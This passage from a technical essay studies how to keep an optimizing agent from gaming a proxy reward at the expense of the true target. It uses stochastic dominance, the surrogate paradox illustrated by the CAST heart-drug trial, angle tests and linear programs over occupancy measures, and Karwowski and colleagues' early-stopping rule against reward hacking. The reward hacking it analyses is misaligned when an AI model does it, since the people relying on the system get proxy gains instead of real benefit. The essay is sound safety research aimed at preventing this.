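E[f(X)] ≥ E[f(Y)] for every increasing function f

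for which both averages exist. The two definitions are equivalent, so first-order dominance is exactly the test that the guard needs when the list contains all increasing functions of the proxy.

Targets with a single step show why the equivalence holds. A target worth 1 if the score reaches t and 0 otherwise has an average value of P(X ≥ t) under X. So if X is less likely than Y to reach some threshold, X has a lower average under the target that steps there. Conversely, any increasing target is a sum of such steps, each adding some value at its own threshold. If X is at least as likely as Y to reach every threshold, its average value is therefore at least as high.

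Option C yields 5 or 10 at even odds. C first-order dominates B because it is certain to reach 5, which B reaches only half the time, and it can also reach 10. C also dominates B statewise, because its worst score equals B's best. A and B remain unranked, because B is more likely to reach 4 and A is more likely to reach 6.

Second-order dominance restricts the targets to functions that are both increasing and concave. A function is concave if each further unit of the proxy adds no more value than the one before. X second-order dominates Y if the distributions differ and E[f(X)] ≥ E[f(Y)] for every such f. Equivalently, X's average shortfall below a threshold is no larger than Y's at every threshold, and is smaller for at least one. Scores above the threshold count as a shortfall of zero.

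Option D yields 3 or 6 at even odds. B and D both average 4.5, and neither first-order dominates the other, because B is more likely to reach 4 and D is more likely to reach 6. But B second-order dominates D, because D is B with added risk. Suppose B's score of 4 is replaced with a gamble that yields 3 two-thirds of the time and 6 one-third of the time, and its score of 5 with a gamble that has the reverse odds. Each gamble has the same average as the score it replaces, and together they yield 3 or 6 at even odds, just as D does. Under a concave target, a gamble is never worth more than its average for certain, so D is never worth more than B.

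The table shows the average value of the four options under different targets.

| Option | Value equals the score | Value stops rising at 5 | Value is the square root of the score | Value is 1 for a score of 6 or more, otherwise 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 0 or 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| B: 4 or 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 0 |
| C: 5 or 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.70 | 0.5 |
| D: 3 or 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.09 | 0.5 |

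C beats B in every column. B does at least as well as D in the first three, which are concave, but not in the last, which could represent an exam with a pass mark of 6. The guard permits more changes if it uses second-order dominance, but the designer then needs a reason to believe that returns diminish. That assumption fails when there is a pass mark or a minimum safe level.

The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same logic in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970) to rank income distributions. There, the probability of a score becomes the share of people with a given income. Option B is then a country where half the people earn 4 and half earn 5, and option D is one where half earn 3 and half earn 6. A country's Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on. Atkinson showed that, for two countries with the same average income,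 the first has at least as much total welfare under every increasing concave function of income exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the second's. People who disagree about how much more a dollar is worth to the poor than to the rich can still agree on such a ranking, but some of them will disagree if the curves cross.

### Which kind of dominance to require

The rule that one should reject any option that another first-order dominates is among the least controversial in decision theory. Tarsney notes that the most widely discussed alternatives to expected utility theory all follow it. If one option first-order dominates another, we can also divide the states of the world finely enough, and rearrange which payoff goes with which state, so that the first option statewise dominates the second. Someone who cares only about the payoffs and their probabilities has no reason to object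 to the rearrangement.

The argument is less secure for a proxy. Suppose one supplier delivers 1 unit of heating fuel in a cold winter and none in a mild one, while another delivers 2 units in a mild winter and none in a cold one. If both kinds of winter are equally likely, the second supplier first-order dominates the first in fuel delivered. But people may need fuel much more in a cold winter. Tarsney would reply that the payoffs should already reflect this, so the comparison should be of the fuel's value. That works when the payoffs measure everything that matters, but a designer who has only the proxy may not know how to correct for this.

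Statewise dominance leaves the two suppliers unranked. It holds exactly when X is at least as good under every target that increases with the proxy in each state, even if the relationship between target and proxy differs from state to state. A designer who suspects that this relationship depends on circumstances should therefore require statewise dominance, or at least compare the distributions separately for each important circumstance. Otherwise, first-order dominance is enough. Engineers can impose first- or second-order dominance as a constraint on an optimizer, including when training a language model.

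### When the action bypasses the proxy

The theorems for first- and second-order dominance apply the same function f to both options. This is justified if the action affects the target only through the proxy. If it also affects the target by another route, a given proxy score may correspond to a lower target value after the action than before. Dominance in the proxy then does not show that the target has improved.

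Medical researchers have studied this problem closely. They often measure a surrogate end point (the proxy), such as blood pressure, because the true end point (the target), such as survival, takes longer to observe. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true end point, yet the treatment makes the true end point worse.

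The standard example concerns drugs for irregular heart rhythms. After a heart attack, people with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed reasonable. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients with at least 6 premature beats an hour who had had a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review of one of the drugs.

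Before the main comparison, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and for 1,727 of them (75%), one of the three study drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on an active drug or to take a placebo. They soon stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. The last row of the table gives the final totals after an average follow-up of 10 months (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

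| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. The trial compared only patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had already suppressed, so the harm can't be explained by an average that hid many patients whose premature beats increased. A dominance test on the number of premature beats would probably have approved the drugs.

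There were 37 more deaths on the drugs than on placebo, and 27 of these were from arrhythmia. The drugs seem to have suppressed the mild irregularities that doctors were counting while making fatal ones more likely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the result for patients who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to other heart conditions that the trial did not study. Evidence that a proxy works or fails in one population may not carry over to another.

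### Conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox

Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the true end point only through the surrogate, which statisticians then call a strong surrogate. They show that it can also occur with surrogates that meet two other standard criteria.

Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 2 points in half of all patients and has no effect on the rest. Each extra point shortens life by one month in the patients who respond, but would lengthen it by two months in the others. The treatment raises the surrogate by 1 point on average, and a 1-point rise in everyone would add an average of half a month of life. But the treatment raises the surrogate only in the patients whom this harms. Each of them loses two months, so the average loss across all patients is one month.

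The treatment in this example never lowers anyone's surrogate, so it passes even the statewise test. The test is misleading because the target does not increase with the surrogate for half of the patients.

Chen and colleagues call a surrogate consistent if it avoids the paradox, and they look for conditions under which a strong surrogate is also consistent. The theorem on first-order dominance suggests a sufficient set of conditions:

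1. The treatment affects the true end point only through the surrogate.
2. For every type of patient, a higher surrogate is never worse.
3. For every type of patient, the treatment either leaves the distribution of the surrogate unchanged or gives a new distribution that first-order dominates the old one.

The theorem then applies to each type separately, so the treatment can't make the average outcome worse for any type or for patients as a whole. The types must account for differences nobody has measured, such as hidden heart damage.

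In *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), the statistician Tyler VanderWeele considered a treatment that raises a surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though the surrogate and the outcome are positively correlated. He proved that at least one of three things must then be true. The treatment may have a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. Some other factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, which makes the surrogate look more beneficial than it is. Or the people whose surrogate the treatment raises may not be the ones who benefit from a higher surrogate, as in the example above.

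In CAST, the drugs most likely caused harm in a way that bypassed the surrogate. A hidden common cause may also have contributed to the mistake, since a badly damaged heart can produce both premature beats and early death. In that case, suppressing the beats would do little to reduce the underlying danger.

These conditions are hard to check because they concern causes and patient types that may not appear in the data. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) therefore proposes conditions that researchers can test because they involve only observed quantities. Other statisticians estimate the risk of the paradox, as in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

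Comparing whole distributions helps with part of the problem. Ju and Geng (2010) argue in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* that for outcomes with many possible levels, a treatment's effect on the distribution may be a better measure than its effect on the average. But individuals can lose even when the distribution improves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a treatment that substantially reduces everyone's risk of stroke. The lower risk helps everyone live longer, yet the treatment itself kills some people. If the admissible targets include each patient's welfare separately, this treatment fails, as the free glasses did when the targets included the welfare of each group of pupils.

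A designer who suspects that an action bypasses the proxy therefore needs to add the other affected features to the list of targets and get some evidence about them. CAST provided this evidence by counting deaths.

### How background noise turns a higher average into dominance

Adding the same independent noise to two options can turn a higher average into first-order dominance, which otherwise seems much harder to achieve. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X and Y have finite averages and E[X] > E[Y], there is always a random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Noise with a finite average cannot make the option with the lower average dominate. Once there is enough noise for dominance, adding more independent noise never removes it.

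Option A, for example, is 50 percentage points less likely than option B to reach any given threshold between 0 and 4, and 50 points more likely to reach any given threshold between 5 and 10. On a graph of these probabilities against the threshold, A's disadvantage covers an area of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and its advantage covers 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A's average is therefore higher by the difference, 0.5.

With noise added, A's advantage at each threshold on this graph becomes a weighted average of its original advantages and disadvantages at nearby thresholds. Each weight depends on how likely the noise is to equal the gap between the two thresholds. If the noise is spread so widely that the weights hardly vary between 0 and 10, A comes out ahead, because the area showing its advantage is larger than the area showing its disadvantage.

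It is difficult to make A come out ahead at every threshold, including extremely low ones. Normally distributed noise can't do this, however large it is, because its probability density falls proportionally faster the further it is from the centre. At very low thresholds, the weights therefore vary enormously between 0 and 10, and they are largest where A is at a disadvantage. Because A can score 0, it remains more likely than B to end with an extremely low total. The noise needs thicker tails, so that its density falls more slowly far from the centre.

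Tarsney, who discovered the effect independently, gives a simple test based on the area of A's advantage divided by the area of its disadvantage, which is 2.5/2 = 1.25. A is sure to dominate if the density of the noise never changes by as much as a factor of 1.25 over a distance of 10, the gap between the best and worst possible scores. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls at a constant exponential rate on both sides of a peak, passes this test if its scale parameter is above about 45. The test is stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation shows that a scale of about 25 is enough. That is a standard deviation of 35, or seventy times the gap between the averages of A and B.

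The amount of noise can be realistic. For a bet with even odds of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes taking the bet dominate refusing it. A normal distribution makes up 99% of the noise, and the remaining 1% supplies the thick tails. They compare the noise's size with the risks people already face from unemployment or changes in house prices.

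### Tarsney's argument and what it means for the guard

Tarsney uses this effect to defend first-order dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. On this theory, an option is permissible exactly when no other option first-order dominates it. At first this looks far too permissive, because it would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

But anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world is also very uncertain about how much there is already, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty has thick tails, partly because a mixture of probability distributions has tails as thick as those of its thickest-tailed member. A person who gives any weight to a thick-tailed hypothesis therefore has thick-tailed uncertainty overall. The objection he considers most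 serious is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it's unclear how to add up its value.

With this background, choosing by dominance is close to maximizing the average in ordinary cases. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its average effect is positive if p is above 25%. Tarsney adds a Laplace background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre, and finds that the action dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 25.2%. The two thresholds are proportionally much further apart for long shots. If the action might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its average effect is positive when p is above 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only when p is above about 0.3%.

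Background noise makes the guard less restrictive. With B as the baseline, A fails the test when there is no noise, but passes if the admissible targets are increasing functions of a total that includes enough background noise. Pomatto and colleagues show that for any finite set of options with different averages and reasonably well-behaved distributions, a suitable form of background noise makes dominance rank them entirely by their averages. With such noise, the agent has to pass up far fewer opportunities.

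For the same reason, the rule is less protective. An agent that accepts almost any change with a higher average proxy score behaves much like the proxy maximizer that the guard was meant to restrain. In the example, the agent gives up a guaranteed score of at least 4 and accepts a 50% chance of scoring 0.

For the target that stops rising at 5, the effect of background noise depends on whether the limit applies to the option's own score or to the total. If it applies to the option's own score, the noise is irrelevant and B is still clearly better. If it applies to the total, the total may be far below 5 whichever option the agent picks, so the full 10 points from A could still count. The argument from background noise is plausible for a charity that wants to save as many lives as possible across the world, but much less so for the safety of one patient or one electricity grid.

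Even where the argument applies, the rule can still be strict about rare disasters. For example, a change might nearly always save one life but have a small chance of killing 2,000 people. Its average effect is positive if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 2,000. With Tarsney's Laplace background, it dominates doing nothing only if that chance is below about 1 in 27 million. A background with thicker tails or a wider spread would raise this limit.

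Background noise also doesn't protect against effects that bypass the proxy. It can change how the guard ranks uncertain numbers of premature heartbeats, but the CAST drugs would still have killed patients through their other effects.

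## Testing whether a change helps every admissible target

Changing policy can alter what an agent does in thousands of states, and the set of admissible targets may be infinite, as it is when the designer admits every reward within some angle of the proxy. The guard can't check infinitely many targets one by one. But if every target is a sum of rewards collected step by step, a single measurement can show whether the change helps every target in a cone. The measurement compares averages, so it doesn't work for a target that levels off once total reward reaches some amount, which still needs a dominance test.

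### A change of policy is a direction

The full list of a policy's discounted visit counts is its occupancy measure, F. Expected reward, the sum of each count times the matching reward, is therefore a dot product:

J(π) = F · R.

Let d be the new policy's occupancy measure minus the baseline's. The gain from switching is then

d · R = |d| |R| cos φ,

where |d| and |R| are the lengths of the two vectors and φ is the angle between them. The gain is positive if φ is less than 90° and negative if it is more. For any one target, half of all directions are therefore improvements.

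A dominating improvement must lie where all of these halves overlap. In a plane, two targets 40° apart leave an overlap 140° wide. The length of d doesn't affect the result, because doubling a change doubles its gain or loss under every target.

Adding a constant to all rewards changes none of these gains, because discounted visits add up to the same total under every policy. More generally, Karwowski and colleagues explain that in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, each occupancy measure is a list of |S||A| numbers, but the measures vary in only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. As before, angles and lengths refer to rewards after projection onto those dimensions.

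### The test for targets within an angle of the proxy

Suppose the designer admits every reward within an angle θ of the proxy P, where θ is less than 90°. If a change d makes an angle φ with the proxy, the admissible target furthest from d is the one that leans directly away from it, at an angle of φ + θ. The change is harmless under that target, and so under all the others, if φ + θ is at most 90°. The test is therefore

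φ ≤ 90° − θ.

Taking cosines of both sides gives a version that uses only quantities a designer might measure:

(gain in proxy) / |d| ≥ sin θ · |P|.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of policy change. It cannot exceed |P|, and it reaches |P| only when the policy moves in the proxy's direction. So a change passes if it raises the proxy at a rate of at least sin θ times this maximum. That is 17% of the maximum for θ = 10°, 50% for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the test is exact, meaning that if a change fails, some admissible reward ranks the old policy above the new one.

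Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives each room a value of 1, and the robot enters each room once a day and either cleans it or skips it. Three numbers then describe a policy: the shares of days on which the robot cleans the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. (The shares for skipping follow from these, and leaving them out doesn't change any angle.) At the baseline, the robot cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy is the vector (1, 1, 1), whose length is √3 ≈ 1.73, so for θ = 30° the ratio must be at least 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ 0.87.

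| | Add the attic and bedroom, skip the kitchen one day in five | Add the attic and bedroom, never clean the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change d | (1, 1, −0.2) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Gain in proxy | 1.8 | 1 |
| Length of d | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Gain per unit of change | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Angle with the proxy | 43° | 71° |
| Result for θ = 30° | passes | fails |

Both changes have the same worst target, which values the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at about 3.07, exactly 30° from the proxy. Under this target, skipping the kitchen one day in five still gains about 1.4, but abandoning it loses about 1.1. The robot could skip the kitchen on up to about 65% of days and still pass. The 71° angle also explains the earlier limit of about 19° for preferring the two smaller rooms to the kitchen, since 90 − 71 = 19.

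The test becomes very selective when there are many states. A quarter of all directions lie within 60° of the proxy in three dimensions, but only about 1 in 20 million do in 100 dimensions. A change made without regard to the proxy will therefore almost never pass. A change that raises the proxy but also alters a lot of unrelated behaviour will often fail, because the unrelated part increases |d| without increasing the gain.

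### A linear program for a finite set of extreme targets

An angle is a crude way to describe what the designer knows. Often the possible targets are all the weighted averages of a few extreme ones. For instance, if the designer knows that the kitchen is worth between 1 and 3 and is sure of the other values, every possible target is a weighted average of the target with the kitchen at 1 and the target with it at 3. The gain under a weighted average of targets is the same weighted average of the gains under each, so a change that does no harm under the extreme targets does no harm under any target between them.

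The designer can then search directly for the best permitted policy by solving a linear program, which is an optimization problem where the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximize P · F

subject to Rᵢ · F ≥ Rᵢ · F_baseline for every extreme target Rᵢ,

where F must also be the occupancy measure of some policy. This last requirement is linear too. No visit count can be negative, and the visits to each state s′ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

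Σₐ F(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ F(s, a) · Pr(s′ | s, a).

Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. Any F that satisfies these conditions belongs to a real policy. Dividing each visit count by the total for its state gives that policy's probability of taking each action there.

The baseline satisfies every constraint, so the program always has a solution, and the solution never has a lower proxy score than the baseline. If the proxy is one of the admissible targets, any increase in it makes the new policy a dominating improvement. Otherwise, the designer also has to check that at least one target has increased.

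In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) developed a closely related program for agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. They treat the true reward as an unknown mixture of k known rewards and use the expert as the baseline. Their program maximizes the smallest gain over the expert across all k rewards, rather than maximizing a proxy. That gain is never negative, because the agent can always copy the expert. They have to estimate the expert's scores from recorded runs, and if each estimate is within ε of the truth, the guaranteed gain shrinks by up to 2ε. A designer with noisy data should therefore require a margin over the baseline's estimated scores instead of just matching them.

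The larger k is, the less the designer knows about the target. If k = 1, the designer knows the target. At the other extreme, each known reward is given for a single action in a single state, and the designer doesn't know which visits are worth more. The total number of discounted visits is fixed, so a policy can't increase visits to one state-action pair without reducing visits to another, and no change passes the test.

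### A case with two targets

Now suppose the robot's battery holds only enough charge each day to clean either the kitchen or the two smaller rooms, the attic and the bedroom. The attic and bedroom are worth 1 each, and the kitchen is worth between 1 and 3. The robot currently cleans the kitchen on six days out of ten, cleans the smaller rooms on three, and stays idle on one. The proxy is the number of rooms cleaned per day.

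Let k, s and i be the shares of days spent on the kitchen, on the smaller rooms and idle. The baseline is worth 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 a day if the kitchen is worth 1, and 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.4 if it is worth 3. The program is

maximize k + 2s

subject to k + 2s ≥ 1.2, 3k + 2s ≥ 2.4, k + s + i = 1, and no share below zero.

Idle days contribute nothing, so the solution has i = 0 and s = 1 − k. The constraints then become 2 − k ≥ 1.2 and 2 + k ≥ 2.4, so k must be between 0.4 and 0.8. The proxy, 2 − k, is highest at k = 0.4, so the robot should clean the kitchen on four days out of ten and the smaller rooms on the other six. This raises the value from 1.2 to 1.6 if the kitchen is worth 1, and leaves it at 2.4 if the kitchen is worth 3.

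None of the three fixed routines would have passed. Always cleaning the smaller rooms scores 2 under both targets, which is too little if the kitchen is worth 3. Always cleaning the kitchen scores only 1 if the kitchen is worth 1, and standing idle scores 0. A designer who tested only fixed routines would have concluded that the baseline couldn't be improved.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, plot each policy as a point with one coordinate for its expected return under each reward. They show that the achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and that each corner can be reached by a deterministic policy. The robot's polytope is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The baseline is at (1.2, 2.4), and the improvements that dominate it fill a small triangle above and to the right of it. Mixing helps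 because that small triangle contains none of the corners. Li and colleagues also show that the policies at neighbouring corners along the undominated edge almost always differ in their action in only one state. In a small, fully known environment, a program can therefore trace that edge one corner at a time instead of comparing every pair of policies.

### Why failure starts at the boundary

The same robot also shows how an agent that simply pursues the proxy goes wrong. Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which always moves in the feasible direction that raises the proxy fastest per unit of policy change. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path.

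The proxy's rewards are 1 for the kitchen, 2 for the smaller rooms and 0 for idle days. Subtracting their average of 1 leaves (0, 1, −1), so the fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace idle days with days spent on the smaller rooms. This change is exactly in the proxy's direction, so it improves every target within 90° of the proxy. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot's value rises from 2.4 to 2.6.

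The movement ends when the robot has no idle days left. Its policy is then on the boundary of the feasible policies, where some action has probability zero. To raise the proxy further, the robot must replace kitchen days with days spent on the smaller rooms. This new direction is 60° from the proxy, and the target with a kitchen worth 3 is about 49° from the proxy on the other side, so the two are about 109° apart. The value under that target falls from 2.6 to 2.0 as the robot gives up the kitchen entirely.

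| Policy | Kitchen days | Days on smaller rooms | Idle days | Proxy, and value if the kitchen is worth 1 | Value if the kitchen is worth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Steepest ascent, at the boundary | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Highest proxy with no loss against the baseline | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In larger environments, steepest ascent hits one boundary after another and changes direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between the path and the proxy never decreases, so more optimization makes failure more likely. A smaller angle between proxy and target makes failure less likely, because the path can turn further before the target starts to fall. In the robot's case, the 60° turn does not lower any target within 30° of the proxy. One such target is the one in which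 the kitchen is worth exactly 2, which gives the same score to a day in the kitchen and a day in the two smaller rooms.

The account assumes that the agent starts away from the boundary, for example by acting at random. But a trusted baseline often takes the same action every time it is in a given state, which puts it at a corner of the feasible set. Optimization can then go wrong from the first step, so the designer has to apply the test immediately.

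### The stopping theorem

Because the angle never decreases along the path, a single threshold is enough. The optimizer produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. Before each step, the method of Karwowski and colleagues computes

(J_P(πᵢ₊₁) − J_P(πᵢ)) / |Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ|

and stops at πᵢ the first time this ratio is below sin θ · |P|. Every step up to that point passed the test, so no admissible target has fallen at any stage. The next step would lower at least one of them, and so would each step after it. (Programmers should follow this rule rather than the pseudocode in the paper, where the inequality in the loop condition points the wrong way.)

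If the ratio does not decline steadily along the optimizer's path, the method may stop sooner than necessary, but every step it has taken is still safe. This guarantee requires θ to be at least as large as the true angle.

According to the corollary that contains the rule, the chosen policy also has the highest worst-case return of any in the sequence. This seems too strong in general, because the return may be about to fall under one target while the policy does worst under another. The worst-case return could then keep rising after the stopping point. In the robot's case the two targets are the same, and stopping at the boundary gives the largest worst-case gain over the baseline.

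The stopping rule is stricter than the guard because it compares each policy with the one before it, whereas the guard compares the final policy with the baseline. With θ = 49°, the stopping rule stops the robot at the boundary, with six kitchen days. The guard would allow it to continue to four, because the earlier gain of 0.2 under the second target offsets the later loss of 0.2. A designer who wants as much of the proxy as possible would prefer four days. Six days gives an equal gain of 0.2 under both extreme targets, and Syed and colleagues' program would also return this policy.

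Stopping can lose true reward, because most admissible targets would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss for a run that stops where it first meets the boundary. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the limit is the greatest distance between any two feasible occupancy measures, minus the product of cos θ and the distance travelled. This limit can be very loose. For the robot it is about 1.32, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the actual shortfall from the best policy is about 0.19 on the same scale.

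The paper also suggests asking for more information about the target when the agent stops. If each answer narrows the angle, the agent can resume, and it provably ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided further answers can narrow the angle to zero.

### Optimizing the worst case directly

The stopping rule can only choose among policies that the optimizer happens to pass through. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for searching all policies at once. Split the occupancy measure into a part that points along the proxy and a part at right angles to it. Among all rewards within θ of the proxy and of the same length, the policy with the best worst-case return is the one that maximizes

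(length along the proxy) − tan θ × (length at right angles).

The second term is a penalty for behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for. With θ = 30°, each unit of that behaviour lowers the objective as much as losing 0.58 units of progress along the proxy. With θ = 0 there is no penalty, and as θ approaches 90° the penalty grows without limit. Any policy that is better than all its neighbours on this objective is also the best overall, so a search can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

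This objective ranks policies by their worst return rather than by their worst change from a baseline. Replacing the occupancy measure F with the change d turns it into a version of the guard. The baseline then scores zero, and a change scores zero or more exactly when it passes the angle test. Maximizing this version finds the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement, not the one with the highest proxy score among those that pass.

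### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in five kinds of small environment. Three were square grids: a plain one with random rewards, one with a penalty-free path to the goal, and one with a cliff beside the goal that the agent could slip over. The other two were branching trees and environments of 2 to 512 states with random transitions. In each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly full optimization, using two methods of making the agent's choices partly random.

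This produced 30,400 data points. In the 19.3% of them mentioned earlier, the true reward peaked and then fell. The drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference, so there is no sign that larger environments are safer in this respect.

With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell after a peak in any experiment. But the rule often stopped the agent far too soon. The table shows how much true reward the agent lost under the rule compared with optimizing the proxy fully, and gives a range where the two softening methods differed.

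| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Results varied widely around these averages. Every kind of environment included runs that lost almost all the reward, while the largest gain from stopping was 62%, in one run on the grid with a safe path. In the random environments, half of the runs lost almost nothing. Losses were smaller when θ was small. The results exclude 320 data points because of numerical problems.

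Much of the lost reward comes from the four-fifths of cases where full optimization did no harm, since stopping early could only reduce reward there. The starting point probably matters too. These agents began with random behaviour, so an agent that stops early still acts partly at random, which can lose a lot of reward next to a cliff. The random start also means that the agents were only guaranteed to do no worse than a random policy. Starting from a competent baseline would give a more useful guarantee, and an agent that stopped immediately would give up less reward.

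The experiments favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had built both rewards and could supply the exact angle between them. A designer would have to use a cautious upper limit on that angle, which makes the agent stop sooner.

### What the designer has to compute

To apply the angle test, a designer needs the gain in the proxy, the distance between the two occupancy measures, the length of the projected proxy, and θ. The designer can easily estimate the gain by running both policies. The distance is much harder to estimate because it depends on the visit count for every state-action pair.

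In a small environment, the designer can calculate the counts exactly by solving a set of linear equations. A 14 by 14 grid with five actions has 980 counts, which a computer can easily handle. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens, and each is a separate state. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) calls the entry-by-entry approach intractable for very large or continuous spaces when extending its own method beyond small problems.

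Projecting the proxy has a similar problem, because the standard formula requires inverting a matrix with one row for every state. Karwowski and colleagues couldn't follow steepest ascent exactly even in their small environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They approximated it with the softened policies.

The linear program grows in the same way. It has one variable for each visit count and needs the transition probabilities of the whole environment. Syed and colleagues give a typical worst-case running time proportional to the size of the problem to the power of 3.5, so a problem with twice as many states could take about eleven times as long to solve. In practice solvers are usually much faster, and in their experiments the program ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier iterative method. The number of extreme targets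 can also become unmanageable. Separate upper and lower limits on ten weights give 1,024 extreme targets, and limits on 50 weights give more than 10^15, which would require a more compact formulation.

Sampling avoids listing every state, but it introduces noise. In a very large environment, two sets of runs from the same policy may share almost no states, so comparing counts directly would mostly measure chance. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proposes fitting a flexible probability distribution, such as a neural network, to the states that a policy visits. Multiplying this distribution by the policy's action probabilities estimates the occupancy measure. Liu and colleagues instead train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's visits from the baseline's, which gives the ratio of visit counts used in the correlation version of the test. Both methods use a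 learned estimate instead of an exact calculation, and an error in the estimate can make a harmful change appear to pass.

For a large neural network, a designer can apply the same geometry to the parameters instead of visit counts. For a very small update, the gain under each target is the dot product of the update and that target's gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the target fastest. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) describes how to find the update with the largest worst-case improvement by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average is zero, no small update improves every target.

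This calculation is feasible for a handful of targets but takes a lot of computation. According to *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), the number of operations grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of targets. Ten targets and a billion parameters would take on the order of 100 billion operations per update and enough memory for ten full gradients. The result also holds only for small updates. Expected reward is linear in the visit counts but not in the parameters, so an update that passes at a tiny step size can lower one of the targets at a larger one.

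## Choosing when the admissible targets disagree

Several changes may pass the tests in the last section, and some that fail may bring large gains under most of the targets. Decision theorists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly for agents who are unsure of probabilities rather than targets, and they disagree about what such agents should do.

### Staying put unless every probability favours a change

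The inertia rule comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. In the standard theory, an agent has a single probability distribution and can rank every pair of options by expected value. Bewley drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair. He proves that the other standard assumptions then lead to a set Π of probability distributions, and that

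x is preferred to y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

Suppose an investment earns 10 if demand is strong and loses 5 if it is weak, and the investor can say only that the chance of strong demand is between 30% and 60%. Investing has an expected gain between −0.5 and 4, and betting against the project has one between −4 and 0.5, so the investor prefers neither to doing nothing. An investor with a single probability would want to take one side of the bet unless its expected gain were exactly zero. Bewley thinks this helps explain why people who disagree about business prospects rarely bet with each other.

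The investor's preferences don't rank investing against doing nothing, so preferences alone don't determine the choice. Bewley therefore adds the inertia assumption that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. The status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do, and an accepted alternative becomes the new status quo. Bewley also assumes that people never choose an option that another available option dominates.

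Bewley admits that inertia is "not a consequence of rationality". Choosing an option that is unranked against the status quo would be just as rational. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the principle that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its consequences are no worse than those of the alternatives. An unranked alternative is not worse, so this principle permits it. The case for using inertia as a guard therefore has to rest on the value of protecting the baseline.

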